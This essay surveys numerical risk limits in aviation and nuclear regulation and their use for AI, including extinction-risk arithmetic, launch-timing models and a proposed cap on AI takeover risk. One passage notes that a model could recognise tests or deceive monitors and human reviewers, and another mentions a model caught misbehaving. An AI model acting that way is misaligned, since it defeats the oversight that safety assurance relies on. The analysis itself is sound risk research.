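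The 10^−6 rate at the start of the derivation is also out of date. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts four fatal jet accidents in 2025, or about one per 20 million flight hours. Boeing lists three, leaving out the Air India crash in Ahmedabad because an international study group had classified its cause as unknown. That crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Starting from the 2025 rate, the same three steps would give a limit of 5×10^−11, twenty times stricter than the current 10^−9. The FAA has kept the current limit because it considers the safety that aircraft achieve in service acceptable.

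The limit also excludes most causes of aircraft crashes. The British estimate attributed 90 percent of severe accidents to these excluded causes. The FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully put a probability on pilot error, so it assumes that pilots will respond correctly if the warning is clear and the workload reasonable. Separate rules cover engines that burst and the aircraft's main structure. Nobody can test every possible state of complex software, so the FAA relies on a disciplined development process instead of a failure rate.

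The FAA doesn't rely on the calculations alone, because they can be wrong. With narrow exceptions, it doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems. It also doesn't accept a calculated probability of 10^−9 as enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

### How maintenance keeps the rate from rising

A failure rate of 10^−9 per flight hour is too low to confirm from flight records. By the rule of three, applied earlier to the nuclear war record, confirming it would take three billion hours without the failure. According to Boeing, all the jets it counts have flown a total of about two billion hours since 1959. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of individual parts, which are much higher, and multiply them. This works only if the parts fail independently, so the FAA also asks manufacturers to look for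 causes that could disable several parts at once, such as a fire or a shared design error.

In one example in the FAA's guide, a main part fails at a rate of 10^−7 per hour and its backup fails, unnoticed, at 4×10^−6 per hour. If nobody ever checks the backup, the chance that it has already failed rises almost linearly at first, and the hazard rate for losing both parts rises with it. After 50,000 hours, the chance that the backup has failed is 18 percent, and the hazard rate is 1.8×10^−8 per hour, 18 times the limit.

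With a check every 1,000 hours, the chance that the backup has failed never exceeds 0.4 percent, and the hazard rate never exceeds 4×10^−10. The FAA would still reject this design, because it wants the chance of a hidden failure of this kind to stay below 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would meet that limit. Each check resets the hazard rate to its starting level, so the rate rises for only a few weeks at a time, rather than for decades.

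A worn part can pass every check and still be close to failing. The FAA tells manufacturers to use the constant failure rate from the flat stretch of the bathtub curve, so they have to make sure that parts don't stay in service past that stretch. If a pump's failure rate starts to climb at 20,000 hours, an airline avoids the increase by replacing the pump at 15,000. Identical parts under the same load need special attention, since a main part and its backup may wear out together.

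A 30-year-old airliner can therefore have a roughly constant rate of system failure, even though its parts would fail more and more often without maintenance. Reactor operators do something similar. In France, they must carry out regular safety reviews and renew their licences, according to Behrens and Özcan's comparison of several industries, *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. In both industries, the method works only if operators know roughly when the failure rate will start to rise and can repair, replace or retire the equipment before then.

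### A tenth of a percent for the neighbours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official NRC history, describes the two goals the agency adopted in 1986. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

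Each year, roughly 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident and 1 in 500 dies of cancer. The limits are 0.1 percent of these rates, or about 1 in 2 million a year for quick deaths and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. The NRC thought that people living near a plant would have no special concern about a risk this small, but it did not claim that anything above 0.1 percent would be significant.

The risk to neighbours is hard to calculate because it depends on how the reactor fails, whether the building around it holds, and how far the radiation spreads. Engineers can more easily estimate how often the reactor's core would overheat and melt. The usual benchmark for this is 10^−4 per reactor-year, or once in 10,000 years of operating one reactor.

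The NRC's outside advisers proposed this figure in 1980. They doubted that anyone could confidently demonstrate a much lower one, given the possibility of earthquakes and sabotage. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, justified the same figure by arguing that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island should happen no more than once in several decades across all reactors. With 250 reactors, a rate of 10^−4 per reactor per year gives an average of one such accident every 40 years.

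According to the NRC's history, the 1983 trial policy included the 10^−4 figure, but the final policy dropped it in favour of "reasonable assurance" that no American plant would suffer severe core damage. The advisers continued to recommend the figure, mainly as a way to judge whether regulations were adequate. Behrens and Özcan give it a stronger role, describing it as a level that American operators have to demonstrate.

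The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had a 10^−4 chance of a meltdown per year, one core would melt every 23 years on average, and the chance of at least one meltdown in a decade would be 36 percent. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, three well-known accidents have destroyed power reactor cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At the benchmark rate, the expected number is two. If accidents happen independently, the chance of three or more would be 32 percent, so the record is consistent with 10^−4.

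Counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns, because three cores melted at Fukushima. The chance of five or more would be 5 percent, but that calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, when the same tsunami had knocked out cooling at all three reactors.

The record is much worse for large releases of radiation. In 1986 the NRC proposed a guideline of 10^−6 per reactor-year for these. At that rate, the expected number in 20,000 reactor-years is 0.02, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 5,000. There have been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the world's reactors as a group have almost certainly not met the American guideline. This doesn't prove that American plants fail to meet it, since the Chernobyl reactor had no containment building like theirs. But the reactors at Fukushima did have containments, and their basic design was American.

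Evidence about the accident risk at a single plant comes mostly from calculation, and the results can change a great deal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In one analysis, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but after some recalculation the factor fell to two.

A yearly limit can also hide short periods of high risk, as with nuclear crises. The NRC (1998) noted that its health goals are annual averages, but risk can be much higher while operators keep the cooling water low in a shut-down reactor.

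### Intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

A single limit makes a risk just below it acceptable and a risk just above it unacceptable, though the two are almost the same. British regulators avoid this by using two limits, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives for the nuclear industry:

| Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop |
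| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more |

The upper limit is about equal to a 43-year-old American man's risk of dying from any cause in ten days. In the middle band, the risk is tolerable only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. A safety measure that costs slightly more than its benefit is therefore still compulsory. Critics find this rule vague and think it encourages excessive caution. Behrens and Özcan report that in practice the British regulator judges each plant separately and relies less on numerical limits than the French and American regulators do.

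Like the nuclear waste policy that Kent used, these limits cap the risk to each individual. A plant next to a city can therefore meet them as easily as one in a remote valley, even though an accident near the city might kill thousands more people.

Some regulators also limit the frequency of large accidents, often with an F–N diagram, which shows how often accidents that kill N or more people may happen. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for accidents that kill at least 10 people, a proportional rule allows 1 in 100,000 for at least 100 deaths and 1 in a million for at least 1,000. Kent's limit for colliders extends this kind of proportional rule to an accident that kills everyone. A stricter rule might lower the permitted frequency a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths.

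In 1980, the NRC's advisers proposed a mild version of the stricter rule, with a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. With this coefficient as an exponent, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000, deaths. If an accident killed all eight billion people alive today, each death would count as about 96 deaths.

One reasonable argument for this extra weight is that a disaster that kills 1,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals and empty a region, which 1,000 accidents that each kill one person would not. It is also reasonable to object that each victim loses as much either way, and that with a fixed safety budget, money spent on preventing rare disasters because of the extra weight could have saved more people from common accidents.

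### What justifies a limit

The aviation limit is based on past performance and requires new aircraft to be about as safe as earlier ones. Its advantage is that engineers already know this is achievable. But the British regulator started from the accident rate of the 1960s without showing that this rate was acceptable. The method also can't set a limit for a technology with no safety record.

The NRC's 0.1 percent is a share of the risk people already face from other accidents. This comparison makes a small number easier to understand, but the allowance grows if other accidents become more common, even though the reactor is no safer. Small additions also accumulate, so a thousand industries that each added 0.1 percent would double everyone's risk.

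The NRC also said that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity. Its advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, which is slightly more electricity than a large reactor produces in a year. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, they proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. Unlike a comparison with car crashes, this one accounts for the danger of what people would use instead of nuclear power.

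For cost-benefit analysis, the NRC in 1983 valued each person-rem of radiation avoided (one rem, a unit of radiation dose, received by one person) at $1,000. A $5 million improvement that prevented 3,000 person-rem would not be worth making, because its benefit would be valued at $3 million. The Atomic Industrial Forum had equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life saved. At that ratio, the NRC's figure implied about $10 million per life.

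Under a cost-benefit rule, a regulator can require improvements at a plant that already meets every limit, if they are cheap enough. The NRC first proposed using the rule this way in 1982. In 1983, it decided to apply the rule mainly to plants that missed a goal, and the final policy left the rule out. The advisers had worried that cost-benefit calculations would dominate safety decisions even though the underlying risk estimates were very uncertain.

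Consent is a further justification. Passengers choose to fly, while people who live near a reactor may have been there before it was built, and their children had no choice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung) mentions that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable. Regulators can't ask every neighbour for permission, so they consult the public instead. The NRC held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, then asked for public comments on its draft. Consultation gives a limit some democratic legitimacy, but the people who bear the risk may still be a minority who objected.

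### Carrying the method over to AI

Koessler and colleagues distinguish a risk threshold from a capability threshold. The aviation and nuclear limits are risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which a company has to add safeguards. A third measure, the computing power used in training, is easy to check but is a much weaker indicator of danger. Under the European Union's AI Act, models need closer scrutiny if their training used 10^25 operations or more.

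They recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a successful biological attack, and analysts expect 20 groups a year to attempt one with its help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 200,000. The model's developer would have to find out what test score corresponds to that increase, and stop or add safeguards before a model reaches that score.

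Nobody can measure an increase of 1 in 200,000 in a terrorist group's chance of success, so Koessler and colleagues think that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates to inform their decisions, but not to determine them. They still see advantages in writing down a risk threshold. Setting it before the results are known makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A risk threshold also puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, so that a company doesn't guard heavily against one and neglect the other. However, a numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates.

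By June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework built on capability thresholds. According to Koessler and colleagues, the companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. That hasn't changed much, judging by the 2026 description of AI thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Behrens and Özcan also point out that in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet the standard, while AI companies have mostly set their own.

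Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts what they thought of 98 statements on the subject. They invited 379 people in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds one. They also agreed that thresholds need a justification, but not on which kind, with options including cost-benefit analysis, the public's preferences, expert opinion and limits borrowed from other industries. The survey had no direct question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so its wording may have encouraged participants to take that for granted.

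### Failure data, stable designs and bounded harm

Showing that an AI system meets a limit such as 10^−9 or 10^−4 would be much harder than adopting the limit, because AI developers lack most of what makes the calculation possible for aircraft.

Aircraft engineers can't observe a failure rate of one in a billion, but they can test the parts and combine the results. An AI company might similarly combine the chance that a model tries to do something dangerous with the chances that automated monitoring and human reviewers miss it, but it has few useful failure rates to work with. To show that monitoring fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, the company would need about 30,000 realistic attempts without a failure, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real use. The safeguards may also fail together, as three reactors did after one tsunami, because a model able to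 deceive the monitor might also deceive the reviewers.

There is also no agreed list of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. The British regulator could assume that an aircraft had at most 100 ways of failing catastrophically because its systems had known functions. If there had been 1,000, the total permitted rate would have been ten times too high. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of functions, so nobody knows how many possible failures the total permitted rate should be divided among.

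AI designs also change too quickly. The FAA bases its failure rates on a fixed design, maintained in an approved way, and asks for a new assessment when a manufacturer modifies it. An airliner design may fly for decades, while Anthropic finished training three new AI models in four months of 2026. A good safety record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor, particularly if the hazard rate is rising. Airlines keep their failure rate constant by replacing old parts with new ones of the same kind, but a new AI model differs from the one it replaces and may be more dangerous.

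Finally, the possible harm from AI has no clear upper bound. Aviation regulators can accept a limit that would in theory permit eight disasters a year, because each kills a few hundred people at most and investigators learn from it. A core melt somewhere in the world every 23 years would be very costly but survivable. If ten AI developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, the same figure as the reactor benchmark, the combined risk would be 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the risk British regulators consider intolerable for a member of the public, and everyone would face it. It amounts to eight million expected deaths a year and a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century.

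## When AI development should resume: weighing yearly risk against deaths and benefits

The reactor benchmark of 1 in 10,000 also appears in an argument about when it would be safe to end a pause in AI development. In spring 2024, Joseph Miller, who was protesting for a halt to more powerful models, published *Why I'm doing PauseAI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader asked him how low the risk would have to be for development to resume. He answered that, given the benefits, he could accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models. He guessed that the coming GPT-5 was about that dangerous, so he would have allowed its release and halted development after that.

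### One in 10,000 for each new model

Miller's limit applies to each model, so the yearly risk depends on how often new models appear. One model a year would mean a 1 percent chance of extinction over a century. Four a year would raise the chance over a century to 3.9 percent, or about 1 in 900,000 per day. Nobody in the discussion gave a daily figure or described a risk profile. But Miller wanted to stop after GPT-5, which suggests he expected later models to be more dangerous.

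Another participant put the risk from GPT-5 at about 1 percent. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and humanity has survived, but this is only weak evidence about who was right, because survival was only 1 percent more likely on Miller's estimate than on the other one. A third participant doubted that GPT-5 would be close to superhuman. Miller doubted it too, but he was not 99.99 percent sure.

Miller was mainly weighing the risk from AI against other dangers that AI might reduce. He listed Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years, which include 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers, 1 in 50 for other man-made dangers and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Excluding AI, the listed risks add up to about 9 percent, or a constant rate of 1 in 1,100 a year, which is 1 in 10,000 every 40 days. A model at Miller's limit of 1 in 10,000 would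 therefore improve humanity's chances if it ended all the other dangers more than 40 days sooner than they would otherwise end. Miller thought AI would probably make these dangers worse before it reduced them. He would accept a higher risk from AI if someone had a concrete plan for using it against them.

Ted Sanders, who had taken part in a forecasting study as an AI-risk sceptic, called Miller's limit "wild". A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Someone correctly replied that any choice between existential risks involves huge numbers of lives on both sides. If every catastrophe on Ord's list killed everyone, the dangers other than AI would account for about seven million expected deaths a year. But releasing the model would directly cause 800,000 expected deaths, and it would save lives only with a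 plan that nobody had.

Another forum member said they would support a pause only if the risk were "greater than 1/3". This limit applies to AI as a whole and Miller's to a single model, but it would still take about 4,000 models at Miller's limit to reach a total risk of one in three.

### Ordinary deaths as a benchmark

One participant thought the estimate of 800,000 expected deaths was far too low, because an AI that might kill everyone might also cause smaller disasters. They assumed that the number of deaths follows a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of at least a given number of deaths rises by a fixed factor each time that number is divided by ten. They used data on wars to set this factor at about 40. If the chance of eight billion deaths is 1 in 10,000, this gives 67.6 million expected deaths, slightly more than the 61 million people who died of all causes in 2023.

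The calculation is seriously flawed because a Pareto distribution has a minimum, here 25 million deaths. The participant was in effect assuming that GPT-5 was certain to kill at least that many people. Allowing for the likely case in which nothing terrible happens would make the expected number of deaths much lower, though still above 800,000.

The comparison with ordinary deaths is still useful. The 67.6 million expected deaths equal a 0.84 percent chance of killing everyone. The 61 million actual deaths amount to 0.76 percent of the world's population, or a risk of about 1 in 48,000 per day for an average person. At a constant rate, Hubinger's ten percent forecast would mean a daily risk from AI of 1 in 35,000, which is higher than the risk from all other causes of death combined.

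This doesn't make 0.76 percent a year an acceptable limit. As Kent argued about asteroids, an industry can't excuse the deaths it causes by pointing to deaths that happen anyway. Ordinary mortality is relevant to the limit only if AI would reduce it. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and stop ageing, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of deaths it could have prevented. Some forum users therefore argue that, since roughly 1 percent of people die each year, delaying superintelligence by a year is worthwhile only if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by at least one percentage point.

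The rule counts deaths equally, regardless of who dies or what they lose. Many people who die in an ordinary year are old and had few years left, while extinction would also kill every child. Ordinary deaths leave families, cities and later generations in place. The rule also assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, although new treatments usually take years to test and distribute.

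Critics add that a society that accepted a 1 percent chance of extinction every year in exchange for faster progress would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century. *how reasonable is taking extinction risk* makes a similar argument about playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. The player would have about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving, so the prize is worthless. Defenders of the rule answer that building superintelligence is a transition risk, which people would take only once. That answer works if a single launch determines whether humanity survives, but not for a limit like Miller's, which allows a new risk with every model.

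### The heart patient

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), makes the most detailed case for accepting a high risk. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient has a small but growing chance of dying each day and can expect to live only a few more months. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but success would bring many healthy years. Bostrom thinks people alive today are in a similar position, because about 170,000 of them die every day and nearly all the rest will die within decades.

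His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives an average person 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is x, launching increases life expectancy when

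(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would be 67 percent.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much people value years in the distant future. If they discount future years by 3 percent a year, the break-even risk falls from 97 to 44 percent. Diminishing returns on extra years have a smaller effect. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so most people must value each extra year less than the one before. When he models this with a standard formula and a typical value from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times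 as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk is still 93 percent. Bostrom also considers the view that living much beyond 70 adds little, which would lower the acceptable risk much further. He rejects it because people's reluctance to live to 150 may come from the poor health they associate with old age.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97 percent risk. He examines only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for other work. Most of his paper also sets aside the choice between launching now and never launching, because people could wait until superintelligence is safer.

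### How long to wait

In the model with waiting, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year before the launch, and at a rate m₁ of 0.07 percent after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r as safety research advances. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. Each further year of waiting lowers the risk at launch, but some people die before they can benefit. At the best launch date, the two effects are equal, and the remaining risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The formulas give these delays:

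| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| *Waiting stops when the risk reaches* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* |

The percentages are relative, so a 10 percent fall reduces a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. Long waits are unnecessary if safety research progresses quickly, and unless the risk is extreme, they are also pointless if progress is very slow. The acceptable risk therefore depends mostly on how quickly safety research can reduce it. For example, it would be foolish to launch at a 19 percent risk if the risk halves every year.

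The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom chose a death rate of 2.5 percent a year because a constant rate at that level gives a life expectancy of 40 years. But human death rates rise with age, as Gompertz found, and most people alive today are young enough to have a low one. The actual rate is 0.76 percent, less than a third of Bostrom's. If the same formula uses the actual rate, and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 6 percent, instead of 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 20 percent, the best delay is about eleven years instead of eight months. The heart patient in Bostrom's own example faces a daily risk that rises, but his model uses a constant one.

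The same formula gives very different results for people of different ages. American men die at a rate of about 0.17 percent a year at 40 and 5.2 percent at 80, according to the Gompertz curve described earlier. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting another year is in the 40-year-old's interest only if the risk is above about 1 percent, and in the 80-year-old's only if it is above 33 percent. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and thinks that prioritising the worst off would favour launching sooner.

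Discounting usually lengthens the best delay because it reduces the value of the centuries of life people could gain. In Bostrom's version, with a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent extends the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

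Safety research may also progress unevenly. Bostrom expects it to be moderately productive before superintelligence is ready, very fast in the first weeks or months when researchers can test the real system, and slower again after a year or so. He sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because the best pause is then usually a few months or years long and comes just before deployment.

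Tests during the pause could help developers decide when to launch. In one version of the model, nobody knows the true risk, and researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by a fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing extinction. The tests quickly expose a very dangerous system, but they can't easily distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, because those systems pass 90 and 80 percent of their tests. Under these assumptions, the best policy has no fixed launch date, and developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

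Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting much less deadly. Bostrom estimates that if treatments cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, people could wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than they now face in ten. He admits that such treatments could change the answer considerably, but readers of the paper complained that he never estimates how likely they are. Waiting would be more dangerous, however, if systems just short of superintelligence spread biological weapons or provoked wars.

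All this assumes that someone can choose the date. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong, including secret development and a loss of credibility if it comes too early. The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* defends a pause even if the overall risk is only 5 percent, but one reply warned that if campaigners tried to stop GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 and nothing bad happened, nobody would listen when a truly dangerous model arrived. This is a real danger for campaigners if the hazard rate rises steeply, because the early models would be nearly harmless even if the warning about later ones were correct. But waiting for clear signs of danger is also risky, because a steeply rising rate leaves little time to react.

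### Putting a price on the risk

Economists can compare a risk of death with other costs by expressing it in money. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, this comes to $5,000 per person a year, or more than 5 percent of GDP.

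Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, more than ten times the cost. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire 1 percent risk. Spending that removes only half of the risk is worth half as much, and if nobody knows how to reduce the risk, even a small budget may be wasted. The method also works best for small risks, because the figure of $10 million a life is based on what people will pay to avoid a small chance of death. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 10 percent risk would be worth $1 million per person, which most people couldn't pay, even over twenty years.

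The calculation also shows how large a risky model's benefits would have to be. If we value every life in the world at the American figure, a risk at Miller's limit of 1 in 10,000 costs each person $1,000, so a single model would have to bring benefits worth $8 trillion. People in poorer countries would pay less to avoid the same risk because they have less money, but that is not a good reason to impose it on them.

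In an earlier model, which Bostrom summarises, Jones considered how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, the yearly risk is 1 percent, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. In the first year, the expected loss is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so running the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

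How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should run it for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a 33 percent chance of extinction. Under a common assumption that makes the value of extra consumption fall faster, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4 percent. The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in both cases. Bostrom notes that the acceptable total risk rises a great deal if AI also reduces ordinary mortality, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

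When a reader asked Miller about a model of this kind, he found it interesting but not very useful for decisions at the time, because its simplifications offset its added rigour. The results above support his view, since a technical assumption about wellbeing changes the acceptable risk more than sevenfold.

### Risking everyone without asking

Unlike a heart patient who decides whether to have surgery, the world's population hasn't been asked whether to build superintelligence. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares releasing a new AI model to a taxi driver risking four lives at an opening bridge to save five minutes. In both cases, the person who decides also risks the lives of people who haven't agreed, and the possible harm is far greater than the hoped-for benefit.

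Häggström himself notes that the odds at the bridge are known, while nobody has a reliable probability of catastrophe for a new AI model. He also notes that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes in a taxi, but that far more than four lives are at stake.

The driver would be wrong even if consent didn't matter, because the benefit is so small. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, saving five minutes justifies at most about a 1 in 4 million risk of death. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient is a better test of the objection about consent, because the benefit is large. Most people think this is wrong even if the operation is likely to succeed. So a calculation like Bostrom's could show that a launch is in people's interest without showing that a company or government has the right to go ahead.

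Consent is hard to turn into a numerical limit on risk. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a permanent ban, because some people don't want a 1,400-year life at any risk. But dying patients who would gladly take the risk haven't agreed to wait either. Opponents of a pause say that a government that blocks a cure harms these patients, much like someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint. Defenders reply that the disease kills the patients, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades. Both sides accept that delay leads to deaths, but they disagree on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If it is, the acceptable risk is lower than any of the calculations above suggest.

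Adding up life-years also ignores how they are distributed among people. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would then roughly break even, though hardly anyone would call it acceptable. The model also assumes that every survivor gets the longer life. If only a tenth of them could get the treatments, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 77 percent.

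A vote would be a weaker form of consent than unanimity, and the public consultation used by nuclear regulators is weaker still. But a majority of living people could vote to take a risk on behalf of people not yet born.

### Future generations

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster AI development mainly because it could benefit the billions of people alive today, through advances such as better medicine and greater prosperity. He says that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone asks how a decision will affect the next several billion years. Others who share his view add that if every possible future person counts equally, there could be so many of them that the interests of everyone alive today would barely matter in comparison.

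This is a good objection to giving future people overwhelming weight, but it doesn't show that they should have none. Governments plan the storage of nuclear waste for centuries, and many living people care whether humanity survives them. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested a test in which people give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, they could then extend the delay before launch from eight months to almost eleven years, which would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from 19 to 6 percent.

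Giving future people more weight makes safety more valuable but does not change how many people die during the delay. If all future lives together matter ten times as much as the lives of everyone alive now, each reduction in extinction risk is worth eleven times as much as before. With the actual death rate of 0.76 percent and the same rate of safety progress, the acceptable risk falls from 6 percent to 0.6 percent. If future lives matter a thousand times as much, it falls to about 1 in 15,000.

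The acceptable risk does not keep falling towards zero if humanity faces other existential risks while it waits. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom also summarises, ignores ordinary deaths and considers only whether humanity survives. In this model, the best time to launch is when waiting another year would raise the chance of a successful launch by no more than the chance that something else wipes out humanity that year. If the other dangers add up to 1 in 1,100 a year, as in Ord's estimates, and superintelligence would end them, the acceptable risk is about 0.9 percent. If they add up to only 1 in 10,000 a year, it is about 0.1 percent. If AI makes the other dangers worse, as Miller feared, they are no reason to hurry.

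| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Launch now or never, living people only, 1,400-year lives | 97% |
| The same, discounting future years by 3% a year | 44% |
| Launch now or never, remaining life expectancy rises only from 40 to 60 | 33% |
| Waiting possible, living people only, Bostrom's death rate | 19% |
| Waiting possible, living people only, actual death rate | 6% |
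| The same, future lives matter ten times as much as present ones | 0.6% |
| The same, future lives matter a thousand times as much | 0.007% |
| Only humanity's survival matters, other dangers are 1 in 1,100 a year | 0.9% |

The last five rows assume that the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year. If it does, and if GPT-5 had been the only launch, Miller's 1 in 10,000 would be right for someone who thinks future lives matter about 650 times as much as present ones. Miller described his views as roughly utilitarian and thought humanity could have an immense future, so he might accept a weight that large or larger.

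The low limits also depend on safety research making progress during the pause. Without that progress, a later launch would be as dangerous as an earlier one, and the choice would again be between launching at that risk and never launching.

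## A proposed monthly cap on the risk of AI takeover

In Bostrom's timing model, one developer chooses one launch date, but a government has to deal with several companies that keep building new models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that outside assessors estimate the risk that each company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and that the US government cap that risk, for example at 1 percent a month.

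The assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees, and they would estimate the risk for a specific period ahead. They couldn't rely on learning from a failure, because nobody could undo an AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, also proposed three simpler rules: a temporary pause, a requirement to reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, and a ban on using models less than nine months old for AI research. In August it thought a risk cap would be best if a government could run it well, because the speed of progress is only a rough indicator of danger. A company could comply with a cap by switching to algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer, or by withdrawing a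 model that it caught misbehaving. The company could also speed up with strong evidence that this was safe.

The cap needs a definition of takeover. An early sign would be that a chief executive can no longer turn off their company's data centre, and a late one would be a billion deaths. Governments may lose the power to intervene long before then.

### Where the 1 percent comes from

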